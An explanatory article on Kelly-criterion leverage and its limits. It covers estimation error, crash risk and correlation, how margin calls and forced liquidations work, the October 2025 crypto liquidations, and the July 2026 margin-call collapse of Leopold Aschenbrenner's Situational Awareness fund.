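With half the estimated Kelly leverage, wealth grows in all three cases. With the full amount, growth falls 25 points short of the best available whether the true edge is half the estimate or 1.5 times it, but the risks are very different. An investor who overestimated the edge is certain to see their starting wealth halve at some point, while one who underestimated it has a 25% chance of the same loss.

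Thorp expects overestimates of the edge to be more common than underestimates. An unusually high forecast tends to be followed by a more ordinary result, and the patterns a trading system found in past data may have been chance. A system that does work attracts other people's money, which reduces its edge. Taxes, commissions and margin rules can change too. Even in blackjack, where a player can calculate the odds precisely, tiredness, mistakes, poor shuffling and cheating lower the true edge.

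Careful measurement also leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose an investor has 25 years of prices for the stock index used earlier, which returned 5 percentage points more than the risk-free rate with a volatility of 16%. The standard error of the average return is 16%/√25, or 3.2 points. A true edge between 1.8 and 8.2 points would be within one standard error, which puts the Kelly leverage between 0.7 and 3.2. An investor who borrowed to reach the central estimate of 1.95 might therefore have almost three times the right leverage. Using daily instead of yearly prices barely helps, because the average return depends only on the first and last prices and the time between them.

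The problem grows when an investor searches through many strategies. The best of 1,000 unrelated and worthless strategies, tested on ten years of data, will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 1 through luck alone. The Kelly formula would then predict excess growth of 50% a year, but actual excess growth at that leverage would be −50%. In *The Axiomatic Trader*, Li (2026) reduces the estimated edge by an amount that rises with the number of strategies tried, so that after enough trials the remaining edge no longer justifies a bet.

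### Fractional Kelly as a correction for error

Statisticians often correct a noisy estimate by shrinking it, which means moving it towards a more plausible value. *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (Rising and Wyner, 2012) connects this practice to betting fractions. According to Hakobyan and Lototsky, the paper shrinks estimated returns towards the risk-free rate, and its results suggest that full Kelly on the shrunken estimates is equivalent to fractional Kelly with full information. For instance, halving the estimated edge halves the Kelly leverage.

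Han, Yu and Mathew (2019), in *Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios*, show that putting sample averages straight into the Kelly formula gives biased positions. When log returns follow a bell curve, the positions are too large on average. They also derive the amount of shrinkage that minimises the expected loss of growth.

Li gives a simple rule for the size of the correction. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of the strategies an investor might find are scattered around zero with standard deviation s, and the investor measures each with a random error of standard deviation τ. The best fraction of the estimated Kelly leverage is then

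**best fraction = s²/(s² + τ²)**

A statistician would shrink the estimate by the same factor. With T years of data, τ is roughly 1/√T. The table applies the rule to strategies whose true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, for an investor who bets against any strategy with a negative estimate.

| Years of data | Best fraction of estimated Kelly | Excess growth at the best fraction | Excess growth at half Kelly | Excess growth at full Kelly |
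|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.5% | −3.1% | −37.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 80% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| No measurement error | 100% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

Full Kelly is never best while any error remains, and after one year of data it is disastrous. Half Kelly is best when the measurement error is as large as the real differences between strategies. Li shows that half is also the most an investor should use after fitting a model as complex as the data can support. An investor who has already shrunk the estimate should bet full Kelly on the shrunk estimate, since reducing the bet as well would correct for the same error twice. The rule's main weakness is that the investor has to guess s.

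More data helps only if the average return stays constant. In Markov's model, volatility adds variance to the final price in proportion to the holding period T, uncertainty about the average return adds it in proportion to T², and gradual drift in that average adds it in proportion to T³. An investor who estimates a return from 25 years of data and then holds the asset for another 25 years faces as much variance from the error in the estimate as from volatility. If the average return also drifts, the drift can add more variance than both.

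*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) proposes a different remedy. Its example is a market in which a stock's price makes one of two moves each round. If the price is equally likely to rise by a half or fall by a third, and cash earns 5% a round, the Kelly strategy puts 20% of wealth into the stock. An investor who wrongly thinks the price is equally likely to triple or fall by two-thirds would put in 46%.

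The remedy uses put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price. The investor divides the money between two portfolios, one that does better than plain Kelly if price moves turn out larger than expected and one that does better if they turn out smaller. Over time the faster-growing portfolio makes up most of the total, so long-run growth is at least as high as with a plain Kelly strategy based on the same mistaken estimate. If the estimate was right, the options make no difference.

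The guarantee holds only in the long run. In simulations, the combined portfolio matched the better of the two after 300 rounds but not after five. The extra profit comes from a gap between option prices and the price moves that follow, so the method depends on option prices reflecting the same mistake the investor makes. Lillo and colleagues leave the extension to continuously moving prices for later work.

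Even a gambler who knows the correct probabilities can overbet if the odds improve after the first bet. With odds of 2 to 1 on a fair coin, the Kelly stake is 25% of wealth. If someone then offers 5 to 1 on the same toss, the rule adds another 22.5%. The total of 47.5% is more than the 40% the gambler would have staked at 5 to 1 from the start. If the odds keep doubling, the gambler stakes a quarter of the remaining money each time and ends up with almost everything on one toss. A trader who buys more whenever the price falls can build up an oversized position in the same way.

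### Jumps and fat tails

The chances given so far assume that prices move without sudden jumps. At leverage L, a sudden drop of more than 1/L wipes out the equity before the borrower can sell. A smaller fall is often enough to force the borrower out at a loss, because lenders usually sell the position before the equity is gone.

Formulas that assume prices move smoothly can badly mislead when applied to a bet that almost always wins. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers an even-money bet with a 99% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is 98% of wealth, so a single loss takes 98% of the gambler's money. Over 252 bets, about the number of trading days in a year, the chance of at least one loss is 92%. Half Kelly limits each loss to 49% of wealth, but here it keeps only 61% of the maximum growth, compared with 75% when prices move smoothly.

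*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) explains that there is no general formula for the chance that repeated bets will take an investor's wealth far below its starting level. The investor has to estimate it by simulating many possible sequences of outcomes.

A small chance of a crash can greatly reduce the best leverage. Suppose the stock index also has a 1% chance each year of halving overnight, but its average return, including crashes, still exceeds the risk-free rate by 5 percentage points.

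| Leverage | Excess growth without crashes | Excess growth with crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 1.44 | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 1.78 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| 1.95 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | minus infinity |

The crash risk lowers the growth-maximising leverage from 1.95 to 1.44. Adding the crashes to the variance in the Kelly formula would give 1.78, but at that leverage wealth grows no faster than it would with no debt. At L = 2 a single crash wipes out all wealth, so expected log growth is minus infinity even though a crash comes only once a century on average.

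An investor cannot estimate the probability of a crash from data alone if the data contains no crashes. Li uses Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that the farmer feeds every morning until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken's record of feedings was accurate, but it contained no killings from which to estimate the risk.

Real prices also have fat tails, meaning extreme moves are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Vlasiuk (2025), in *Lévy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals*, works out the effect on leverage using Lévy-stable distributions, a family that includes the bell curve. Their parameter α is 2 for the bell curve, and lower values mean fatter tails. Below 2 the variance is infinite, so the usual Kelly formula, which divides by the variance, no longer works.

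An investor with leverage L loses everything if the asset falls by 1/L between trades. Any chance of this makes expected log growth minus infinity, so maximising expected log growth would rule out nearly all borrowing, because few assets are certain never to fall that far. Vlasiuk instead caps leverage at 1 divided by a loss that the asset will exceed only rarely, such as once in 1,000 periods.

Under this cap, an investor who adjusts the position less often can borrow less. The size of a rare loss grows in proportion to τ^(1/α), where τ is the time between adjustments. Suppose a 1-in-1,000 daily loss is 5%, which limits an investor who adjusts daily to leverage of 20. The table shows the limit for an investor who adjusts every 20 trading days, ignoring the average return.

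| Tail thickness | 1-in-1,000 loss over 20 days | Leverage cap |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (α = 2) | 22% | 4.5 |
| Fat tails (α = 1.5) | 37% | 2.7 |

Within the cap, the growth-maximising leverage varies roughly in proportion to τ^(1 − 2/α), where τ is the time between adjustments. Under a bell curve (α = 2), it doesn't depend on how often the investor adjusts. With α = 1.5, adjusting every 20 days instead of every day lowers it by about 63%.

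These rules apply over a limited range of holding periods, beyond which returns are distributed more like a bell curve. Vlasiuk derives them mathematically and shows no market data, so the value of 1.5 is only an illustration. Even at the limit, a borrower with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything each month has about an 11% chance of doing so within ten years.

### Bets that fail together

Combining investments raises the Kelly leverage much less if they tend to lose at the same time. Brockwell gives the Kelly formula for several investments at once, which takes their correlations into account. For n investments with the same edge and volatility, and a correlation of ρ between every pair, it reduces to

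**total Kelly leverage = n × (Kelly leverage for one)/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Suppose an investor finds ten strategies, each with the same edge and volatility as the stock index, and believes they are independent. The formula sets total leverage at 19.5. The table shows what happens at that leverage if the strategies are actually correlated.

| True correlation | Correct total leverage | Multiple of Kelly the investor is using | Excess growth |
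|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 1.45 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 | −39% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 | −171% |

A correlation of 0.11, which an investor could easily overlook in a short record, removes all the excess growth. With 100 strategies, a correlation of 0.01 would do the same. An investor who borrows heavily because their bets seem independent therefore needs to know the correlations very precisely.

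*Conformal Kelly* (2026), which tests ways of sizing investments, calls correlation the biggest theoretical gap in sizing each asset separately. Accounting for correlation made no difference in those tests because a limit on total leverage was already restricting position sizes. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how much correlation would harm an investor without such a limit. A full Kelly calculation for all the assets together did far worse than sizing them one by one, partly because its positions were unstable.

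Average correlations can also hide a shared cause of failure. A borrower with leverage of 3 might spread the money equally over ten companies, each with a 1% chance of collapsing in a given year. Each holding is worth 30% of the borrower's equity, so four collapses would wipe it out. The chance of four or more collapses in a year is about one in 500,000 if the companies fail independently, but one in 100 if all ten depend on the same bank and collapse only when it does.

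## How margin calls and forced liquidation work

Lenders sell a borrower's position before the equity is gone because they might have to bear any loss beyond it. The sale can make the borrower miss a recovery that starts the next day.

### From the purchase to the forced sale

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a guide to margin accounts from the US securities regulator, illustrates the stages with an example. An investor buys $16,000 of shares with $8,000 of their own money and $8,000 borrowed from a broker, so leverage is L = 2. The investor's $8,000 is the initial margin, the equity needed to open the position, and the shares are collateral for the loan.

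The broker then revalues the shares as the price changes. In US stock accounts, brokers have usually done this once a day at the previous day's closing price, under the definition in *Interpretations of Rule 4210* (2024) from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. Crypto exchanges revalue positions continuously.

Suppose the shares fall to $12,000. The debt is still $8,000, so equity is $4,000, a third of the position. The broker can issue a margin call if this ratio is below the maintenance margin (m), the smallest ratio of equity to position that the lender allows. At m = 25%, the investor needs $3,000 of equity and has enough. At m = 40%, the requirement is $4,800, so the broker can call for the missing $800.

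The investor can deposit $800 or sell $2,000 of shares. The sale shrinks the position to $10,000, so the $4,000 of equity makes up 40% of it. The required sale equals the missing equity divided by m, so at m = 5%, the investor must sell $20 of the asset for each missing dollar.

FINRA requires brokers to collect missing margin as promptly as possible and within 15 business days, but the customer has no right to that time. According to the SEC, most margin agreements let a broker sell even before a deadline it has given the customer. The broker may not have to issue a margin call at all, and it chooses which shares to sell. FINRA's *2264. Margin Disclosure Statement* warns customers that the broker can also sell assets in their other accounts at the firm, and that they owe any remaining shortfall.

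### How far the price has to fall

Take a borrower with equity of 1, a position of L and a debt of L − 1. If the price falls by a fraction d, the position is worth L(1 − d) and the equity is 1 − Ld. The margin call comes when equity equals m times the position:

**1 − Ld = mL(1 − d)**

Solving for d gives the fall that triggers the call:

**d = (1 − mL)/(L(1 − m))**

With leverage of L = 2 and a maintenance margin of m = 25%, the price fall that triggers a margin call is 0.5/1.5, or about 33%. With L = 10 and m = 5%, it is 0.5/9.5, or about 5.3%.

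| Leverage at purchase | Maintenance margin | Fall that triggers a call | Equity already lost | Fall that removes all equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 55.6% | 83% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 25% | 33.3% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 16.7% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 16.7% | 67% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 5.3% | 53% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.0% | 51% | 2% |

If we ignore average growth and assume prices move smoothly, a stock index with a volatility of 16% has about a 1% chance of falling a third below its starting level within a year, and about a 74% chance of falling 5.3% below it. In roughly a third of the cases where it falls 5.3%, the index still ends the year above where it started. A borrower at L = 10 can therefore be right about the market's direction and still lose about half their money.

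Suppose the same borrower starts with $100 of equity, and the price falls 6% and then returns to its starting level. Someone with no debt loses nothing, but the borrower's lender sells the whole position when the price is down 5.3%, leaving $47 that doesn't benefit from the rebound. If the borrower immediately bought again at L = 10, the price would have to rise 11% to restore the $100, twice the rise needed to bring the price back to its starting level.

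### Selling to keep leverage constant

A borrower who keeps leverage constant, as the Kelly formula assumes, can avoid margin calls, but only by selling after every fall.

After a fall of d, the borrower holds L(1 − d) of the asset and has equity of 1 − Ld. Keeping leverage at L means holding only L(1 − Ld). The difference is the amount to sell, as a multiple of starting equity:

**sale = L(L − 1)d**

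At L = 4, for example, a 10% fall reduces a $400 position to $360 and $100 of equity to $60. The borrower can now hold only four times $60, or $240, and so has to sell $120, a third of the remaining position. The next table shows the sales after a 5% fall for borrowers who each start with $100.

| Leverage | Position after the fall | Equity after the fall | Sale needed | Share of the remaining position |
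|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 | $95 | $0 | 0% |
| 2 | $190 | $90 | $10 | 5% |
| 4 | $380 | $80 | $60 | 16% |
| 10 | $950 | $50 | $450 | 47% |

A borrower who waits for a margin call must also sell as prices fall, but starts later and at higher leverage. With a maintenance margin of m, the lender's limit on leverage is 1/m, which is 4 when m = 25% and 20 when m = 5%. At that limit, each further 1% fall in price forces the borrower to sell 3% of the position if leverage is 4, and 19% if it is 20.

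### How forced sales lower prices and cause more sales

One borrower's sales rarely move a market, but many borrowers who hold the same asset can receive margin calls at the same time. Suppose such borrowers own a tenth of an asset and keep their leverage at 4, and that selling 1% of the asset's total supply lowers its price by 1%. After a 1% fall, they sell about 3% of their holdings, or 0.3% of the supply, which lowers the price by another 0.3%. The next round of sales lowers it by 0.09%, and so on, for a total fall of about 1.4%. At a leverage of 10, each round is 90% as large as the one before, and the total fall is 10%. At 11 or more, the rounds do not shrink, so the price keeps falling until the borrowers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

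*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates a market with a single asset. Many traders buy and sell almost at random around a fixed value, while ten funds buy only when the price is below that value. The funds borrow without interest, up to a maximum leverage that the banks set. Outside investors move money towards funds with good recent returns.

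When the funds cannot borrow, they buy as the price falls, which slightly calms the market, and returns roughly follow a bell curve. When they can borrow, a fund at its limit has to sell as the price falls, at a rate proportional to L(L − 1), where L is its leverage. With a maximum leverage of 10, extreme falls became far more common. A fall twice as large was only about six times rarer, whereas under a bell curve it can be thousands of times rarer. The largest falls all came when leverage was at its maximum, and the random traders were usually behaving normally at the time.

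Between crashes, the funds with the most leverage earned the highest returns and attracted the most money. Average leverage therefore kept rising until a crash wiped out most of the aggressive funds. Thurner and colleagues also tested banks that tighten their limits when volatility rises, which is sensible for a bank with one borrower. At least for maximum leverage between 7 and 15, more funds defaulted when every bank did this, because the banks all demanded sales when volatility was already rising.

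Thurner and colleagues point out that there would be no spiral if funds never sold into a falling market and the bank took over and kept failed funds' shares. A newer simulation, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), supports only part of their account. Leverage again produced extreme price moves, but mainly when the price was only weakly tied to an underlying value. Volatile periods clustered together because of that weak tie, and leverage hardly changed the clustering.

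### When lenders raise the margin

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models a market in which lenders can change their terms at any time. Speculators buy from people who want to sell at once and hold the asset until other buyers arrive. The speculators' capital has to cover the margin on everything they hold. Lenders set that margin high enough to cover all but the rarest price moves, such as the worst 1%.

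Lenders who know an asset's true value can lower the margin when the price drops too far, because they expect a recovery, but lenders who see only prices may take a sharp fall as a sign of higher volatility and raise the margin. Speculators then have to cut their positions just when sellers need buyers, which pushes the price down and the margin up again. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a margin spiral. Margin spirals and loss spirals make each other worse. A loss spiral starts when a falling price uses up the capital of speculators who already own the asset, so that they have to sell too.

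Their numerical example shows how a small loss can cause a large fall in price. The asset is worth 120 and customers want to sell 30 shares. At that price the margin is about 30 a share, so speculators with capital of 900 can just about buy them all. The price can settle at 120 or at about 94, where the margin is higher and speculators can afford fewer shares. If the speculators lose 150 of their capital on other business, they can no longer afford 30 shares at 120, and the price can settle only at a much lower level. The speculators own none of the asset at the start, so the margin spiral alone causes the drop.

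The numbers are illustrative, but Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that margins on S&P 500 futures did rise in the crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007. In October 1987 the margin per contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A trader who held as many contracts as their capital allowed would have had to close two-thirds of them, even without losing any money.

American brokers can raise their margin requirements for stocks at any time without notice, and FINRA can impose higher ones when it judges that market conditions call for them. Suppose an investor with $100 of equity buys $200 of shares at m = 25%, which should allow a 33% fall before a margin call. The price drops 10%, leaving $80 of equity in a $180 position, and the broker raises m to 50%. The investor must now deposit $10 or sell $20 of shares. The distance given by the trigger formula is safe only while the lender keeps m unchanged.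 In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, speculators do best to keep some capital in reserve in case margins rise.

### The limits in late 2026

The amount a trader can borrow varies enormously between markets.

| Market | Typical maximum leverage at purchase | What happens when equity runs short |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, ordinary margin account | 2 | The broker usually issues a call but can sell at once |
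| Hedge fund borrowing from a prime broker | Set by private contract | Depends on the contract |
| US stock-index futures | About 10 to 15 | The trader must add margin or the broker closes the position |
| Crypto perpetual futures | Up to 125 on some exchanges | The exchange liquidates automatically |

For US shares, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T lets investors borrow up to half the purchase price. FINRA sets the minimum maintenance margin at 25%, and the SEC reports that many brokers require 30% to 40%. These rules barely allow the Kelly leverage of 1.95 in the earlier stock-index example. They would stop the trader with $100 from opening the $300 position or using that trader's Kelly leverage of 5.

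Frequent day traders also used to need at least $25,000 in their accounts, but FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) abolished that minimum from 4 June 2026. Brokers must instead check that customers have enough equity for the positions they take during the day. They can do this by blocking trades in real time or by making one calculation a day. If a customer habitually fails to cover shortfalls promptly and leaves one open for five business days, the broker must stop the customer from borrowing more for up to 90 days. Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to switch, so both sets of rules are in use. The change makes day trading easier for people with small accounts but doesn't change ordinary maintenance margins.

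Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, the divisions of large banks that finance funds and hold their securities. Each fund negotiates its own terms, so there is no public limit comparable to Regulation T. Loans against assets that lenders consider safe can allow far more leverage than stock accounts. Thurner and colleagues report that investors could reach leverage of 60 on top-rated mortgage securities in 2006, shortly before many such securities collapsed in value.

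Perpetual futures allow the most leverage. A perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date that gives a trader exposure to an asset's price. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the asset's. Traders post collateral instead of paying for the asset, and because the contract never expires, they have to keep enough collateral for as long as they hold it. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), this makes the result depend more on the path of prices than it does with ordinary futures.

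*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) distinguishes two ways of holding collateral. With isolated margin, the trader sets aside separate collateral for each asset. With cross margin, one pool supports every position, so profits on one can keep another open, but a large loss on one can put them all at risk of liquidation.

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position, so L = 10. The exchange might liquidate the position after a 9% fall, when $100 of equity remains. If it can sell before the fall reaches 10%, it recovers everything it is owed. But if the price suddenly drops 12% and the exchange can sell only at that level, the position has lost $1,200, $200 more than the trader put up.

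Exchanges keep insurance funds for such shortfalls. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes winning positions to cover the losers' debts, which is called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges rank the winners by profit multiplied by leverage and close the highest-ranked positions first. Chitra estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures is on exchanges that use this ranking. Clearing houses for conventional derivatives can also share out losses, but only among their member firms and through a mostly manual process.

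Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent but creates a risk that no margin formula accounts for. A trader who owns one cryptocurrency and bets against another may have little overall risk, much like Thorp's paired positions. If the exchange closes the winning side in a crash, the trader is left with the losing side. Chitra also argues that the system encourages reckless bets because other traders will cover part of the losses.

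### The crypto crash of October 2025

On 10 October 2025 President Trump said he would impose an additional 100% tariff on China. Bitcoin, which had reached a record high days earlier, fell by more than 12%, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025). Prices fell sharply for about half an hour and then partly recovered.

With a maintenance margin of 1%, a 12% fall liquidates any position opened at the starting price with leverage above about 7.8. Traders with leverage of 5 could have kept their Bitcoin and benefited from the partial recovery, but those with leverage of 10 would have lost their positions unless they added collateral in time.

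Exchanges liquidated a record $19 billion of leveraged positions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). That figure is the value of the positions, so the traders' own losses were smaller. The true total may be higher, because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. For that reason, *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026) treats $19 billion as a minimum, according to the industry site Proof of Talk.

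The tariff announcement started the fall, and forced sales made it worse. *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (FTI Consulting, 2025) points out that crypto markets trade around the clock and lack the automatic trading halts that interrupt crashes on stock exchanges. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, three tokens used as collateral also briefly traded well below the value of the assets they normally track. A trader who had pledged one of them could face liquidation even if the position had not moved.

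Binance paid about $283 million to affected users within two days, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Bloomberg puts its total compensation offers at around $600 million. Changpeng Zhao, the exchange's founder, denies that Binance was a main cause of the crash, and Binance says prices had fallen before the tokens lost their value.

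The losses exhausted insurance funds, and several large exchanges resorted to auto-deleveraging. One of them, Hyperliquid, used it to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. By the end of November, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half, while Binance's had recovered. Some traders blamed Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging for the difference, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

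Jaupi reports in *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* that the exchange BitMEX found the losses fell more heavily on market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell, than on ordinary traders. BitMEX blamed a feedback loop in which auto-deleveraging harmed the firms that other traders relied on to buy.

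## Funds that grew on borrowed money and were forced to sell

Stock funds face the same danger as crypto traders, although their lenders usually take days to act instead of seconds. In July 2026 margin calls nearly destroyed Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay of the same name predicted that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. The fund borrowed heavily, bought shares in data-centre companies such as CoreWeave and memory-chip makers such as SK Hynix, and bet against software companies, which he expected AI to displace.

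The fund gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026, according to an investor letter described in SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). It then lost 67% in July and 65% over the third quarter. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, which relies on a letter reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September. These figures are consistent, because a 439% gain followed by a 65% loss leaves 5.39 × 0.35 ≈ 1.89 times the original money. Since the loss was smaller over the quarter than in July, the fund must have gained about 6% in August and September, after it had repaid its loans.

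### Investment gains and new money

The fund started with about $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, according to Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, puts the figure at just over $100 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had well over $20 billion about two years later.

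Much of that growth came from new deposits. The next table compares the fund's reported size at each date with the size it would have reached since the previous date through returns alone. It uses gains of 47% for the first half of 2025 (Longterm Wiki) and 33% and 56% for the next two quarters (Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*). It ignores any return in the last weeks of 2024.

| Date | Reported size | Size from returns alone since the previous date |
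|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2024 | $0.225 billion | |
| October 2025 | $1.5 billion | $0.44 billion |
| January 2026 | Over $4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| End of June 2026 | $20 billion to $45 billion | $21.6 billion |

The October figure comes from Goldman's profile of Aschenbrenner in Fortune (2025). Less than a third of it came from returns, so most of the fund's early growth came from new investors. In the first half of 2026, by contrast, gains on money already in the fund could account for nearly all of its growth up to about $20 billion.

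According to The Free Press' *How to lose 35 billion*, the widely quoted gain of 1,000% comes from a Wall Street Journal report in June and includes a 270% gain in the first five months of 2026. The quarterly returns confirm the 1,000% figure, since they compound to 11.3 times the starting value by the end of May. By the end of June the multiple was about 16, a gain of more than 1,500%.

The fund's regulatory filings have caused some confusion about its size. The filing for March 2026 showed $13.7 billion of positions, but *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) points out that $8.46 billion of this was put options on semiconductor companies, counted at the value of the underlying shares. Such filings also leave out short positions and stakes in private companies, so they don't measure a fund's capital or its debts.

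### Two weeks in July

In the second half of July, most of the fund's AI shares fell by more than 30%, and the software shares it had bet against rose by a similar amount, according to The Free Press. The semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, describes what followed, relying mostly on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell too. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund's sales to meet those demands pushed prices down further.

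Aschenbrenner tried to raise cash from the fund's private holdings, including $3.5 billion of its stake in the AI company Anthropic, but the deal fell through. Before markets opened on 30 July, the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market value. Varma's *Trading 000* reports that the Financial Times put that portfolio at roughly $16 billion, so the discount cost the fund at least $1.6 billion on top of its earlier losses. Aschenbrenner used the proceeds to repay the banks. About $10 billion remained, including the Anthropic stake.

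Duprey puts the fund's maximum leverage at four times equity, while Roytburg reports that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would make L between 4 and 5. Neither figure can have applied to the whole fund throughout the decline, because at L = 4 a 30% drop removes 120% of equity, before any losses on the software shares. The reported leverage probably describes the listed portfolio, with private holdings providing extra capital. The fund was also selling as prices fell.

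The dollar loss is less certain than the percentage. The Free Press gives about $35 billion, the difference between a reported peak of $45 billion and the $10 billion left. But a 67% loss would have reduced $45 billion of capital to about $15 billion. The $45 billion may have included assets bought with borrowed money, in which case part of the difference was repaid debt. If the fund had $10 billion left after a 67% loss, it had about $30 billion beforehand and lost about $20 billion.

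### What early and late investors kept

A $100 investment that gains 1,000% grows to $1,100, and a 65% loss then reduces it to $385. Someone who invests $100 just before the loss is left with $35. The next table makes the same comparison with the fund's reported returns.

| Date of a $100 investment | Value at the end of June 2026 | Value at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1,644 | $575 |
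| July 2025 | $1,118 | $391 |
| Start of 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| End of May 2026 | $146 | $51 |
| End of June 2026 | $100 | $35 |

Someone who invested at the start of 2025 had a growth rate of about 1.0 a year even after the collapse, enough to multiply money a thousandfold in seven years. But someone who invested in the month before the collapse needs to roughly double or triple what is left to break even.

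Individual investors' results may not match the table. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that the trading firm Jane Street, which invests in the fund, said its stake was flat on the year but still up overall. The fund was up about 80% at the time. Jane Street may have added money during the year or invested on different terms.

### Why a correct forecast was not enough

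The companies the fund backed continued to grow. Duprey reports that revenue at Nebius, a data-centre company, rose 571% and profit at SK Hynix rose 632%, yet their shares fell between 27% and 51% in a month. An investor without debt could have waited to see whether the shares recovered. The fund's forecasts covered the next several years, but banks could call in its loans within days.

Concentration made this worse. CoreWeave, SanDisk and IREN made up three-quarters of the portfolio, according to Duprey. All three depend on spending on AI infrastructure, so doubts about that spending could hurt them all at once. The bets against software companies were supposed to offset such losses, but those shares rose as the AI shares fell. HumbleDollar (2026) describes how the size of the fund's orders and their focus on AI shares also let other traders guess who was selling.

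Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly". The article defines full Kelly as seeking the highest possible return without regard for risk, but the Kelly formula accounts for volatility, and the fund may have borrowed more than the formula allows. If the fund's shares had a yearly volatility of 60%, which is plausible for a few AI hardware companies, leverage of 4 would be full Kelly only with an expected return of 4 × 0.6², or 144 percentage points a year, above the cost of the loan. If the expected return were less than 72 points above that cost, the leverage would be more than twice Kelly, and the fund would have done better to hold cash.

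The fund's shares may have exceeded even that threshold in early 2026. But under the assumptions used earlier to correct for errors in the estimated edge, an investor with 21 months of data should use only about 30% of the estimated Kelly leverage.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, attributes the collapse to conviction, a habit that investors admire. He argues that conviction drives the concentration and leverage that turn bad months into ruin (Knab, 2026, *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*). On this view, the problem was how much money the fund risked because of the manager's confidence in AI, rather than the bet on AI itself.

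Conviction has a place in the Kelly formula, because a larger edge justifies a larger position. Varun argues that Aschenbrenner succeeded mostly because he was right about AI well before others, which suggests that his edge was real. But Kelly leverage depends on volatility as well as edge, and confidence that AI will transform the economy doesn't make a memory-chip maker's shares less volatile. A manager who is certain of a forecast may also see no need to allow for errors in estimating the edge.

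### The fund's explanation and its plans to return

In a letter to investors on 30 July, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility. He compared the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", and blamed part of the loss on short sellers who had targeted the fund's positions. He promised to operate without leverage as an unshakeable principle, according to 凤凰网's *大跌67%！“AI股神”道歉，基金资产急剧缩水* (2026), a Chinese news report.

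The fund's forced sale was only partly like a bank run. Its lenders made it sell shares that might have recovered, much as depositors can bring down a sound bank by all withdrawing their money at once. But the fund had chosen to finance volatile shares with money that lenders could recall quickly. It had eight employees, four of them investment professionals, which left few people to challenge that choice.

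A second letter, dated 24 November, explained that bets against the chipmaker Micron and software companies had failed to protect the fund, according to 虎嗅网's *前OpenAI研究员阿申布伦纳：AI已开始加速自身研发，2028年或迎来超级智能* (2026). The fund had stopped short selling and borrowing from prime brokers, but it still held options. Fully paid options also magnify gains and losses, but the buyer can lose only the price paid and never faces a margin call.

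Aschenbrenner now expects to sell short again one day and may borrow again, though less than before. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, quotes his new standard: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". He is hiring a chief risk officer.

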